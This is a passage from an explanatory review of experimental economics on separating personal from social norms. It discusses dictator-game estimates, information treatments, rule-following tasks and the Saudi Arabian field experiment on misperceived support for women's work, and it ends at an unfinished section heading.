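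The personal and social ratings were closely correlated, at 0.65 to 0.76 across the four games. But a participant's two ratings of the same action differed in about half of all cases, from 48% in the punishment game to 56% in the game with a tax. These differences were widespread, with around nine in ten participants giving different ratings in 25% to 75% of cases.

### Private and public choices

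Of the 250 participants, 127 made their choices in private. The other 123 learned at the start of the session that they would later have to stand up, say their first name and read out all their choices. The announcement was meant to make them care more about what others thought. The table shows the weights that Bašić and Verrina estimated.

| Game | Money, private | Money, public | Social norm, private | Social norm, public | Personal norm, private | Personal norm, public |
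|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.727 | 0.805 | 0.734 | 2.149 | 1.399 | 1.631 |
| Dictator with tax | 0.338 | 0.146 | 0.628 | 0.973 | 0.765 | 0.691 |
| Ultimatum | 0.514 | 0.635 | 0.561 | 0.922 | 0.819 | 0.655 |
| Punishment | 0.989 | 0.676 | 0.628 | 0.256 | 0.712 | 1.076 |
| All games | 0.443 | 0.265 | 0.514 | 0.966 | 0.933 | 0.944 |

In the private dictator game, the weights imply that people would give up about €3.85 to move from the worst to the best personal rating, but only €2.02 for the same improvement in the social rating. The standard errors of the two norm weights are 0.32 and 0.37, so chance could easily explain this difference. The evidence that personal norms matter at all is stronger, because their weight was significant in every private game, whereas the social weight was not significant in the ultimatum game.

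Comparing the full model with simpler ones supports the same conclusion. Across the private games, adding personal norms to a model with money and social norms improved the fit considerably, and by more than adding social norms to a model with money and personal norms did. The model with both kinds of norm was the best by the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra terms, in nine of ten comparisons across games and treatments. The exception was the public punishment game, where personal norms and money were enough.

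Publicity raised the social weight in the dictator game from 0.734 to 2.149 but hardly changed the personal weight. Suppose that Anna and Ben can each either keep €8 or split €10 equally, and that both give the equal split the top rating on the personal and social scales. Anna personally disapproves of keeping €8 (-0.6) but thinks that society mildly accepts it (0.2). Ben mildly accepts it himself (0.2) but thinks that society disapproves (-0.6). With the private weights, the chance of keeping €8 is 34% for Anna and 47% for Ben. With the public weights, it falls to 13% for Anna and 9% for Ben, so Ben becomes the less likely of the two to keep the money.

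The effect differed between games. The social weight did not change significantly in the ultimatum or punishment games. In the game with a tax, it rose significantly when Bašić and Verrina assumed that the money weight stayed the same. When they let the money weight change too, it fell significantly in their logit model, and the rise in the social weight was no longer significant. The rise was still significant in a linear version of the model. Bašić and Verrina speculate that an audience may encourage people to share but not to punish.

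Across all games, the personal weight was about 0.94 both in private and in public, while the money weight was lower in public. The best personal rating was therefore worth €4.21 more than the worst in private and €7.12 more in public. The personal norm was stable only in its logit weight, which also depends on how predictable people's choices were. The ratio of the social to the personal weight avoids this problem, and it rose from 0.55 in private to 1.02 in public. Making choices public clearly made social norms more important relative to personal ones, but it is less clear that people's willingness to pay for their own principles stayed the same.

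### Three other explanations for the personal weight

People might have given noble answers online and then shared money in the laboratory to impress the researchers. Bašić and Verrina tested this with 208 new participants, some of whom received their earnings in sealed envelopes so the experimenters could not connect a person with a choice. The personal weight across all games was 1.13 for the sealed-envelope group, not significantly different from that of a control group with the ordinary procedure.

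People might also have tried to be consistent with their earlier answers, though this was harder because they had answered more than 80 questions online about four weeks before. Bašić and Verrina asked participants how well they remembered the online session, then repeated the analysis with only those who rated their memory below the middle of the scale. The personal weight in this group was 1.005, slightly higher than in the main results.

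Three results count against the most serious possibility, which is that people gave high personal ratings to whatever they wanted to do. In that case, *P* would measure their overall preference and would predict their choices for that reason. Participants chose an action with their highest personal rating only 52% of the time. Money and social norms also improved the predictions, and they should have added little if *P* already reflected everything people cared about. The personal weight remained significant even after Bašić and Verrina removed the top-rated actions from the data.

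In 13% of cases, the action that people personally rated highest did not fall between the most profitable action and the one they thought society approved of most. For example, someone might think that society favours giving €5 but consider €6 the right amount. Someone who cared only about money and social norms would not prefer to give €6, so a preference of that kind can't explain these ratings. However, someone who enjoys being generous might prefer to give €6 without feeling any duty to, and the test can't rule out that such people mistook their generous tastes for moral views.

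### What the data must contain

An analyst can separate the weights only if the data meet these conditions:

- Personal and social ratings differ for some actions.
- The researcher measures the ratings separately from the choice that they are meant to explain.
- Payoffs vary, and don't simply rise and fall with the ratings.

If everyone's personal rating equals their social rating, the model becomes *u* = *βπ* + (*γ* + *δ*)*S*, and researchers can estimate only the sum of the two norm weights, however many participants they add. In the private dictator game, that sum was 2.133. If the ratings had not differed, social and personal weights of 2.133 and 0 would have fitted the data as well as 0 and 2.133, or any other pair with the same total.

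The estimates are less precise when the two sets of ratings are highly correlated. In an ordinary regression with two predictors, a correlation of 0.72, as in the dictator game, makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large as they would be if the predictors were unrelated. A correlation of 0.95 would make them about 3.2 times as large. The effect in a conditional logit is similar, though the exact figures differ. Errors in the ratings can also bias the estimates. If people know their own views better than society's, *S* contains more noise than *P*, and the estimated weight on personal norms may include some of the influence of social norms.

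A researcher can choose situations in which the ratings are likely to differ. Bašić and Verrina collected both ratings for seven more games, including a trust game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. The ratings there differed in 77% of cases, and their correlation was only 0.13. The direction of the difference also varied. In the ordinary dictator game, people tended to find selfish actions more acceptable personally than socially. They tended to be stricter than they thought society was about lying for profit, and about dictator games in which the recipient was a charity or the dictator was entitled to the money. An analyst therefore can't estimate personal norms by adjusting social ratings up or down by a fixed amount.

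Payoffs matter because good behaviour usually costs people money. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, each of the first four dollars the dictator gives raises the rating by 0.16 to 0.30. If dictators could give no more than $4, a weak interest in money would look much like a strong interest in the norm. The equal split helps tell the two apart because giving the fifth dollar raises the rating by 0.73. The bully game also helps because it changes the ratings but not the payoffs.

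The analyst also has to know which payoffs people thought they faced. This is easy in a dictator game, but in the ultimatum game a responder's earnings depend on the offer. Bašić and Verrina calculated what each minimum demand would have earned on average, given the offers proposers actually made. If responders expected different offers, the estimated weight on money may be wrong, which could also affect the estimated weights on norms.

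### Justifying a choice after making it

If people rate their views after making a choice and adjust those views to fit it, the model will wrongly treat the ratings as a cause of the choice.

Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2021) faced this risk in *Personal norms in the online public good game*. They placed 164 people from the UK in groups of four and gave each person 10 tokens. Each token contributed earned every group member 0.6 tokens, so the giver lost 0.4 tokens while the group received 2.4 in total. After deciding, participants said how much one ought to contribute, how much they thought the others had contributed, and how much they thought the others believed one ought to contribute.

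People's own views of what one ought to give matched their contributions exactly in 65% of cases, while their expectations of what others would give and of what others approved of each did so in only about a quarter. In a regression with all three answers, contributions rose by 0.99 tokens for each extra token that people thought one ought to give, and by 0.62 for each extra token that they expected others to give. The estimate for what they thought others approved of was -0.29, which taken literally means that people gave less when they thought others wanted more. When Catola and colleagues left people's own views out of the regression, this estimate was 0.23, which is not significantly different from zero. The change of sign probably reflects how closely the three answers are related.

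To test for self-justification, Catola and colleagues asked the same questions of 104 other people who did not play the game. Average answers did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the researchers concluded that self-justification was not a problem. But the averages could match even if players did adjust their answers, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two players both think people ought to give 6 tokens. One gives 2 and then lowers her answer to 3, while the other gives 10 and raises his to 9. Their average is still 6, but their views now appear to explain their choices. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after the game, or collect the ratings weeks in advance, as Bašić and Verrina did.

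A bonus like the one that reduced self-serving answers for Fallucchi and colleagues can't help here, because nobody can check a personal opinion.

### Different people behind one average

A model with one set of weights can describe a population well without describing anyone in it. Suppose half of an office's employees are like Anna and care only about their own view (*δ* = 2, *γ* = 0). The other half are like Ben and care only about the social norm (*γ* = 2, *δ* = 0). Replying to a message on Sunday and waiting until Monday pay the same. People who approve of one action and disapprove of the other rate them 1 and -1. The table shows the chance of a reply.

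| Situation | Anna's type | Ben's type | True average | Model with one type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and society both favour replying | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Society favours replying, employees oppose it | 2% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Society doesn't mind, employees oppose it | 2% | 50% | 26% | 12% |

An analyst who observes the first two situations will estimate that everyone gives each norm a weight of 1, which fits the average behaviour perfectly. But if society stops caring about Sunday replies, the model predicts that 12% of employees will reply, when the true figure is 26%. The prediction is too low because employees of Ben's type have no opinion strong enough to act on and now choose at random, whereas the model gives everyone a moderately strong one.

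The estimates by Bašić and Verrina have the same limitation, since they don't show whether each participant gives some weight to both norms or whether some participants follow one norm and the rest follow the other. Four games per person are too few to estimate each person's weights with any confidence. A researcher who wants to know whether Anna or Ben is more typical needs many choices from each person, including choices where the norms conflict, or an independent measure of how much each person cares about norms.

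### Predicting a choice and causing it

A personal weight of 1.399 doesn't show how much people's choices would change if someone changed their view of what is right. Kind people may consider sharing right and also enjoy it. If they share because they enjoy it, persuading others that sharing is right will have less effect than the weight would lead us to predict. Bašić and Verrina acknowledge that they did not manipulate personal norms or the weight that people give them.

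The experimenters randomly assigned sessions to the private and public treatments, so the increase in the social weight is good evidence of the effect of publicity. But they varied who would hear about the choices, not the social norm itself, so the estimate of *γ* still depends on comparing actions and people whose ratings happened to differ.

The model also treats personal and social norms as separate at the time of the choice, although they influence each other over the years. Bašić and Verrina describe personal norms as values that people have internalised, often from society. A campaign that changed people's beliefs about the social norm might slowly change their own views too, so its eventual effect could be larger than *γ* alone implies.

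### Measuring the tendency to follow rules

An independent measure of how much a person cares about norms would help separate the types. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) designed one in which obeying a rule costs money and benefits nobody. Each participant starts with €8 and guides a stick figure past five red traffic lights, losing €0.08 per second. Each light turns green after five seconds, but the figure can walk on before then. The instructions include the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." Participants keep about €6 if they never wait and about €4 if they always do. A taste for equality or generosity gives no reason to wait, because waiting doesn't affect anyone else's earnings.

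People who waited longer gave more in the dictator game and demanded more as responders in the ultimatum game. When Kimbrough and Vostroknutov combined ratings and choices in a conditional logit, people more inclined to follow the rule tended to give the norm more weight. This supports the idea that people differ in how much they care about norms in general.

The results for contributions to a public good are harder to interpret. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov secretly placed rule-followers in some groups and rule-breakers in others. Contributions held up among the rule-followers and quickly declined among the rule-breakers. But in groups formed without regard to the traffic-light task, waiting did not correlate with contributing. They explain this by a norm of contributing only as long as others do, which would allow rule-breakers to cause everyone else to contribute less. They later asked other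 participants to rate actions in these games, and the ratings were largely consistent with this explanation. Still, anyone using the task to predict behaviour would need to know the norm in detail beforehand.

*A Portable Method of Eliciting Respect for Social Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) replaced traffic lights with two buckets because traffic rules vary between countries. Participants earn 10 cents for each ball they put in the yellow bucket and 5 cents for each one in the blue bucket, but they read that "the rule is to put the balls into the blue bucket". If each further violation feels worse than the last, a person will keep breaking the rule until the extra discomfort outweighs the extra 5 cents. The number of balls in the blue bucket then indicates how strongly the person feels about rules.

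In total, 1,090 people in Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United States completed the task. In every country, some people followed the rule completely, some ignored it and others followed it in part. Among the 180 people who also played a dictator game, the correlation between using the blue bucket and giving was 0.31. It was 0.51 in the United States and 0.42 in the Netherlands, but only 0.06 in Canada. The two are related, but a correlation of 0.31 leaves about 90% of the variation in giving unexplained, so the task is a poor guide to any one person's generosity.

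The same experiments revealed a problem for models that use average ratings. People who often broke the rule rated selfish divisions in the dictator game as less inappropriate than rule-followers did, though both groups considered the equal split best. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov suggest that rule-breakers may be excusing their own selfishness. Whatever the reason, a person's norm weight and their beliefs about the norm aren't independent. Suppose a dictator rates keeping $8 as less appropriate than splitting equally, but the gap between her two ratings is only three-quarters of the average gap. If an analyst uses the average ratings to explain her choices between the two, her estimated norm weight will be three-quarters of its true value. The analyst will mistake her milder view of what the norm requires for a weaker concern with following it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov recommend measuring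 ratings, rule-following and choices in the same people.

It is also unclear why people follow the rule. In *Why people follow rules* (2025), Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo studied a simplified version with one traffic light in experiments with 14,034 participants. About 70% waited for the light when they weren't asked about the payoffs beforehand. When they first answered questions about what waiting would cost them, 58% still waited. In an abstract version without a traffic light, 60% followed the rule, so the high rate wasn't just a habit from driving.

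Gächter and colleagues then asked other people whether participants would follow the rule and whether breaking it was socially appropriate. Even though participants acted alone and anonymously, others expected them to obey and thought they should. The researchers also asked people what they would do if different shares of other people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. Some said they would obey whatever others did or thought, but on average people's willingness to obey depended on both. The researchers conclude that unconditional respect for rules and social expectations together explain most of the obedience.

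The task therefore does not separate a person's own respect for rules from their beliefs about what others do and approve of. Anna may wait at the light because she thinks rules deserve respect, while Ben may wait because he assumes that most people wait and think one should. They receive the same score, even if Ben would cross after learning that hardly anyone else had waited.

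## Changing what people expect of others and watching what they do

Anna and Ben may do equally well in the traffic-light task, but they should react differently to news about other people. In an information treatment, researchers tell a randomly chosen group of participants what other people did or approved of, then compare that group's choices with the other participants' choices. If told that few people comply or approve, Anna should choose as she did before, while Ben should stop complying.

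Comparing people who already hold different expectations wouldn't show whether those expectations cause their behaviour. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2013), in *Elicited beliefs and social information in modified dictator games*, sorted dictators into selfish, competitive, inequality-averse and welfare-maximising types, and found that a person's type was clearly related to what they expected other dictators to do. Generous people may therefore expect others to be generous without that expectation causing their own generosity. Random assignment removes this problem because the groups differ, on average, only in what they read.

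### How to run an information treatment

1. Find people who have already faced the choice, and record what they did and what they think one ought to do. The messages will report these figures.
2. Write messages that state clearly whose behaviour or opinions they describe.
3. Assign the messages at random.
4. Check that people's expectations changed, using the methods described earlier. Ask about both kinds of expectation, even if the message mentions only one.
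5. Let people make a real choice.
6. Compare the groups by the message they read, and not by what they say they believe.

Researchers can easily pick the wrong people at step 2. *Nudging with Care* (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019) describes work on sanitation in India in which family and close friends influenced people's decisions but neighbours, to the researchers' surprise, did not. A message about neighbours would have had little effect there, even on people who cared a lot about what others did.

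A researcher can separate the two kinds of expectation by crossing them in a 2×2 design, with one group for each combination. The table uses invented figures to show what percentage of dictators in each group would split the money equally. In every row except the last, all the dictators have the same kind of motive. The last row describes a mixed population.

| Motive | Most shared, most approve of sharing | Most shared, few approve | Few shared, most approve | Few shared, few approve |
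|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view or taste | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Doing what others do | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Doing what others approve of | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Social norm in Bicchieri's sense | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Half do what others do, half what others approve of | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The researcher needs all four groups to recognise a social norm, because under a norm each expectation matters only if the other is in place. Suppose participants already believe that most people approve of sharing, and the researcher varies only what they read about others' behaviour. Sharing would fall from 60% to 20% both among people who follow a social norm and among people who just copy others.

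Real populations are usually mixed. If half the dictators were like Anna and half followed a social norm, the four figures would be 60, 40, 40 and 40. A population in which everyone responded half as strongly to the norm would produce the same figures.

### When behaviour and opinions conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao used information treatments in their 2009 dictator game. Dictators divided $10 after reading one or two statements about a session held the year before. One statement reported that 60% of dictators had shared the money approximately equally, and another that 60% had said dictators *should* do so. Two more reported that 60% had kept as much as possible and that 60% had said dictators *should* do that. The table shows the percentages that Wang's *Normative Expectations and Subjective Beliefs* (2022) reports for dictators who read a single statement. "Fairly" means an approximately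 equal split.

| Statement about the earlier session | Expected to give fairly | Expected to think one should | Gave fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most shared | 64 | 68 | 52 |
| Most kept as much as possible | 37 | 41 | 33 |
| Most said one should share | 60 | 67 | 48 |
| Most said one should keep as much as possible | 18 | 25 | 21 |

Each statement moved both expectations. The two statements about behaviour produced a difference of 27 points both in what dictators expected others to do and in what they expected others to approve of. For the two statements about opinions, both differences were 42 points. The expectations moved so closely together that these four groups can't show which one affected giving.

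Bicchieri and Xiao therefore gave two further groups conflicting statements. When dictators read that most people had shared but most had said one should keep the money, 45% gave fairly. This was more than the 21% among those who read only about the selfish opinion (one-tailed p = 0.05), and not significantly less than the 52% among those who read only about the fair behaviour. In the opposite conflict, where most had approved of sharing but most had kept the money, giving was closer to the level among dictators who read only about the selfish behaviour, but neither comparison was significant.

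A regression on all the dictators' stated expectations gave a similar result. Dictators' chance of giving fairly rose by roughly 1.2 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the share of dictators they expected to give fairly. The estimate for normative expectations was about -0.6 and not significant (p = 0.13). Bicchieri and Xiao concluded that what people expect others to do affects their giving, and that what they expect others to approve of has no significant effect once the first expectation is taken into account.

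This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Wang doesn't give the number of participants, but the p-values imply only about 20 dictators per group, if the groups were similar in size. With so few people, the experiment could miss a considerable effect of normative expectations. It also lacked a group that read two statements that agreed and a group that read nothing, so it covered only part of the 2×2.

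Dictators also stated their expectations after dividing the money, and those who had kept it may have told themselves that others did too. Bicchieri and Dimant report an experiment in which people had to say whether most earlier participants had lied about a die roll. Of those who knew they would soon have a chance to lie themselves, 63% said that most had lied, compared with 47% of those who didn't know. People did not distort their beliefs about whether others approved of lying. If the same happens in dictator games, the regression will exaggerate the influence of empirical expectations but not that of normative ones.

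It is also unclear whether dictators believed the conflicting statements. Bicchieri and Dimant argue that people readily infer approval from behaviour, but are slower to infer behaviour from approval because words and deeds often differ. A dictator who reads that most people shared may therefore doubt that most of them favoured keeping the money. Yet in the table above, the statement that most people favoured keeping it lowered expectations of fair behaviour to 18%, further than the statement that most had kept it. Perhaps dictators assumed that anyone willing to defend keeping the money would certainly keep it themselves.

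### Changing the average opinion, or how much people agree

Normative expectations had a clearer effect when d'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Social Norms with Private Values*, told people only about opinions. Each dictator had €10, and the experimenters doubled whatever the dictator gave, which makes the right gift debatable. Giving €3 leaves the two players almost equal, at €7 and €6. Giving €5 means keeping half the original sum, and giving €10 produces the largest total.

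Before playing, participants saw what people in a pilot study had said a dictator should give. One group saw a default set of answers, another saw answers with a lower average but the same variance, and a third saw answers with the same average but a higher variance. Participants who saw the lower average gave less than the default group, while those who saw the higher variance gave about the same on average, but their gifts varied more.

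In the simplest version of the model by d'Adda and colleagues, everyone agrees on the right gift, *N*, and a dictator chooses the gift *x* that minimises

*x* + (*N* − *x*)²/(2*θ*),

where a higher *θ* means that she cares less about the norm. The first term is the money she gives up, and the second is her discomfort at missing the norm. The minimum is at *x* = *N* − *θ*, or at zero if *θ* exceeds *N*. If *N* is 5 and *θ* is 2, she gives €3. If *N* falls to 4, she gives €2.

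The full model allows people to disagree, and the more they do, the less weight each person gives to others' views relative to their own. As a simplified example, suppose three dictators personally favour giving €2, €5 and €8, and each believes others favour €5 on average. If others' views get 80% of the weight, the three aim for €4.40, €5 and €5.60. If disagreement cuts that weight to 40%, they aim for €3.20, €5 and €6.80. The range widens but the average stays the same, so disagreement doesn't have to make people more selfish, and it can make their own values easier to infer from what they do.

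The messages changed beliefs about others' opinions most, but they also changed other beliefs, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate normative expectations. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that these expectations don't matter. Others' opinions may influence people more when they have no evidence that everyone ignores those opinions. Dictators in one of Bicchieri and Xiao's conflict groups did have such evidence.

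### Watching one other person

People often learn about norms by watching others. Gächter, Gerhards and Nosenzo (2017), in *The Importance of Peers for Compliance with Norms of Fair Sharing*, studied this with 850 participants. Two dictators each had £12 and could transfer up to £4 to the same recipient, who started with nothing. The second dictator saw the first one's transfer before choosing.

A generous first dictator also makes the recipient richer, which may reduce the second dictator's reason to give. To separate this effect from the influence of the first dictator's example, Gächter and colleagues added games in which chance, rather than another dictator, determined how much the recipient already had. They also ran a version of each game that let dictators take money. Other participants used Krupka and Weber's coordination game to rate how appropriate each transfer was.

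The first dictator's choice strongly affected the ratings. Raters considered it more acceptable for the second dictator to give little when the first had given little, but less acceptable when chance had left the recipient with little. The first dictator influenced ratings less in the version with taking, so a bad example seems to weaken some norms less than others.

On average, the second dictator's gifts were unrelated to the first's, although they should have risen with them if people followed these ratings. But dictators gave significantly less when chance had made the recipient richer. A generous first dictator may therefore have had a modest effect, by offsetting the usual fall in giving to a richer recipient, but this is much less than we would expect from the ratings.

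One possible reason is that dictators respond in opposite ways. Some gave more after a generous peer, some gave less and others didn't react, as in an earlier experiment by Panchanathan and colleagues. Gächter and colleagues also found that participants disagreed about the norm and differed in how willing they were to follow it. Another possible reason is that one person's choice is weak evidence of what most people do, so Ben may see a stingy dictator and conclude only that this dictator is stingy.

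### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

The best-known field experiment of this kind examined a suspected case of pluralistic ignorance in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final say over whether their wives worked, and few women worked outside the home. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested whether husbands were acting on their own views or on mistaken beliefs about what other men thought.

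In October 2017, researchers invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area and on average knew about half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

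A random half of the men then saw charts of the actual answers in their session. Afterwards, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. In the control group, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who saw the charts (two-sided p = 0.03).

The increase came from men who hadn't initially overestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%. Among men who had overestimated it, the rate fell from 31% to 28%, which chance could easily explain. We would expect this pattern if beliefs about others mattered, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

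Three to five months later, interviewers reached most of the men by phone and could match 381 of them to their earlier answers.

| Reported by husbands | Control | Saw the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife works outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 44% | 57% |

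All the differences are statistically significant except the one in employment, which the study was too small to measure well. The job service sent women weekly lists of vacancies, so the applications may have resulted partly from the service and not only from a lasting change in beliefs. The answer about driving lessons was hypothetical, but the job service doesn't explain it.

To check whether the men had overstated their own support, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. Half of them received a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Some lists included the statement about working women and others did not, so the difference in the average count gives the share who support it without revealing any individual's answer. Estimated support was 80%, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly.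 Men's guesses about what others truly believed were also very similar to their guesses about what others had answered.

In a later survey, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives underestimated support by 40 points on average, while men who discussed it very often underestimated it by 4. The misperception may persist because men don't discuss the subject, or men may avoid discussing it because they fear disapproval.

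Misjudging other men's views is only part of what keeps these women at home, since about two-thirds of the men who saw the charts still took the $5. They may have had doubts about childcare or the jobs on offer, or their wives may not have wanted a job. The experiment used the sign-up decision to measure what husbands were willing to do, but didn't ask the wives what they wanted.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. It told a randomly chosen group of the women that 82% of young married men in the national survey supported women working outside the home. The share choosing the mall rose from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there rose from 15% to 26%. This is more convincing evidence than the first experiment that the information changed behaviour,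 because the women made their own decisions and actually did the work. The experiment doesn't show why the information had this effect. Women may have worried less about what people would think, or been more confident that their husbands would agree.

### Has the result held up?

According to *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?* (Iversen, Barooah and colleagues, 2026), researchers have since extended the Saudi finding of this misperception to countries with 80% of the world's population.

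Recent evidence on changing behaviour is more mixed. In *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá. Almost everyone supported working mothers, but both men and women underestimated others' support, especially fathers' support, and often misjudged their own partner's view. Personalised information about local attitudes reduced these errors. Men who received it became 9 percentage points more likely to put their wife forward for a scarce place on a career-building course. Women's choices hardly changed, though one to two months later they reported searching harder for jobs. The effects were concentrated among women already active in the labour market.

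Boltz and colleagues also measured people's own attitudes after the intervention, which the Saudi study did not do, and found them essentially unchanged. This result makes it more likely that the men in Bogotá acted differently because they had learned something about others, and not because the information had persuaded them that mothers should work.

The evidence from health campaigns is less encouraging. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials from developed countries. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often, they found that the messages did not improve health behaviours. But they noted that few of the trials had checked whether the messages changed what people believed about others. The messages may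 have failed because people's health habits don't depend on those beliefs, or because the beliefs never changed. Flecke told the University of Innsbruck that some interventions had worked and that researchers should now look into why.

### What else a message can change

When behaviour does change, the cause may not be a conditional preference, because people also use others' behaviour as evidence about their options. Bicchieri and Dimant describe a British trial in which doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after learning that 80% of their local colleagues prescribed fewer than they did. The doctors may have wanted to fit in, or they may have concluded that they were making a clinical mistake, which would have led them to cut prescriptions even if they didn't care what colleagues thought of them.

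Men in Saudi Arabia might have inferred from the wide support for women's work that many employers were willing to hire women, so Bursztyn and colleagues asked them to estimate how many private firms had workplaces suitable for both sexes. The charts raised these estimates only slightly, and generally not significantly. Such a check can test only the explanations that the researcher has thought of. The dictator game avoids the problem because dictators already know exactly what each option pays.

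A message can also change a person's own view of what is right. Anna might read that most people consider an equal split too generous, find their reasons plausible and start keeping more. She would look like Ben in the results, although her choice still follows her own judgement. Researchers can detect this by asking participants about their personal norms after the message, preferably in a separate random group. In Saudi Arabia, the effect was just as large among the men who already supported women's work and so didn't need persuading. But reading the charts might still have made them more confident in their opinion.

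Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to see. A man could easily do so if he had to choose whether to help his wife find a job right after reading about support for working women. To reduce this risk, Bursztyn and colleagues mixed in questions about unemployment insurance and the minimum wage, and made the helpful answer cost $5. However, the control group saw no charts, so the groups differed both in what they believed and in whether the researchers had drawn their attention to the subject. It is better to give everyone a message and vary only the figure. Bicchieri and Xiao did this, as did d'Adda and colleagues, though a dictator who reads that most people kept the money may still take it as a hint about what the researcher wants. An employer or a different research team can also collect the outcome later, when participants no longer connect it with the message.

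Normative messages can even change the two expectations in opposite directions. Bicchieri and Dimant give the example of telling teachers that they ought to come to work. Teachers may infer that many colleagues stay away, since otherwise nobody would need to tell them. If attendance doesn't improve, a researcher might wrongly conclude that teachers ignore what others think of them.

A lack of response is the hardest result to interpret. People may have an unconditional preference, but they may also have distrusted the message, already known the figure, or thought it described the wrong group. In one trust game, players learned that most people had returned at least half of the money, but not how much returning it had cost them. Bicchieri and Dimant suggest that players who faced a high cost assumed the figure came from people who had faced a low one. A message that lowers expected compliance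 from 90% to 70% may also fail to change behavior because 70% is still enough for everyone to keep complying.

Suppose half of a population shares, and sharing falls by half a percentage point for each one-point drop in people's estimate of how many others share. A message that lowers the estimate by 30 points should reduce sharing by 15 points, which an experiment with about 170 people per group would usually detect. If the message lowers the estimate by only 5 points, sharing should fall by 2.5 points, and the researcher would need more than 6,000 people per group to detect it as reliably. A researcher who runs a small experiment with a weak message will therefore tend to miss the effect and mistake Ben, who follows a norm, for Anna, who acts on personal preference.

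### Random information as an instrument

Once researchers know how far a message moved people's beliefs, they can estimate how strongly the beliefs affect behaviour. They use the random message as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in the beliefs that has nothing to do with people's personalities. With one belief and one message, the estimate is

effect of the belief = change in behaviour ÷ change in belief.

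In the Saudi experiment, the charts raised sign-ups by 8.5 percentage points. If every man accepted the figure he saw, the average belief rose by 24 points, from 63% to 87%, and each point of perceived support raised sign-ups by 0.36 points. If beliefs rose by only 13 points, the difference found in the follow-up survey, the effect per point was nearly twice as large.

The calculation assumes that the message affects behaviour only by changing the belief in question. If it also persuades people, teaches them about jobs or suggests what the researcher wants, the estimated effect of the belief will include those effects too. Dividing the averages also gives only a rough answer here, because the charts raised most men's estimates but lowered others'. Bursztyn and colleagues instead related sign-ups to the size of each man's correction, controlling for his original guess and his own opinion.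 A correction one standard deviation larger raised the sign-up rate by 6.9 points.

Separating empirical from normative expectations requires at least two messages that move them in different proportions. Let *a* be the effect of each point of empirical expectation and *b* the effect of each point of normative expectation. The statements about behaviour used by Bicchieri and Xiao changed both expectations by 27 points and fair giving by 19. The statements about opinions changed both by 42 points and fair giving by 27. This gives

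27*a* + 27*b* = 19

42*a* + 42*b* = 27.

The equations put the sum of *a* and *b* at about 0.7 or 0.64, but they don't determine how it divides between them, and larger groups wouldn't help. A message about behaviour might instead change empirical expectations by 30 points, normative expectations by 10 and giving by 17, while a message about opinions might change the same three measures by 10, 30 and 11. The equations would then be 30*a* + 10*b* = 17 and 10*a* + 30*b* = 11, so *a* would be 0.5 and *b* would be 0.2. This is why conflicting statements are useful, and why researchers should measure both expectations in every group.

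Even this method assumes that the two effects are additive. Under a social norm in Bicchieri's sense they aren't, and researchers need the combined messages of the full 2×2 design to test this.

The result applies to people whose beliefs the message changed. It may not hold for those who already knew the figure or refused to believe it, because they may care about others more or less than the rest.

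### True messages that mislead

Many experimental economists refuse to deceive participants, so a researcher who wants to change expectations has to find true statements that lead participants to expect different things. Bicchieri and Xiao could report that 60% of dictators had shared in one session and that 60% had kept as much as possible in another. D'Adda and colleagues showed participants different distributions of answers from a pilot study. Each statement may be accurate, but a participant who takes it to describe people in general can form a false belief that the researcher intended.

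One remedy is to show each participant the choices of ten earlier players, drawn at random, and to tell them how the ten were drawn. Some participants would see eight who shared and others only three, which gives the researcher random variation in beliefs without selecting examples to favour high or low sharing. Such small samples would mislead some participants, but they would know the sample size, and the researcher could show everyone the full results afterwards. A correction like the one in Saudi Arabia raises less difficulty, because the researchers showed men the complete results for their own session and so moved their beliefs towards the truth.

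Accurate information can still do harm. Bicchieri and Dimant report that when households in one study learned how much electricity others used, heavy users cut back but light users began to use more. They warn that publicising how common corruption is can make it seem normal. People who aren't in the experiment may also bear the consequences. In the Saudi experiment, husbands made a choice about their wives' working lives, and those who chose the job service had to hand over their wives' contact details.

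## Changing who can see the choice and whether it can be avoided

Researchers can also change whether anyone will know that a participant didn't do what others expected, without changing what the participant believes others expect. Ben may still believe that most people split the money and think he should. But he may stop splitting it if nobody will learn what he did, or if he can leave before the other player hears that there was money to share. Anna, who acts on her own conviction, should choose as before.

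### Who can see whom

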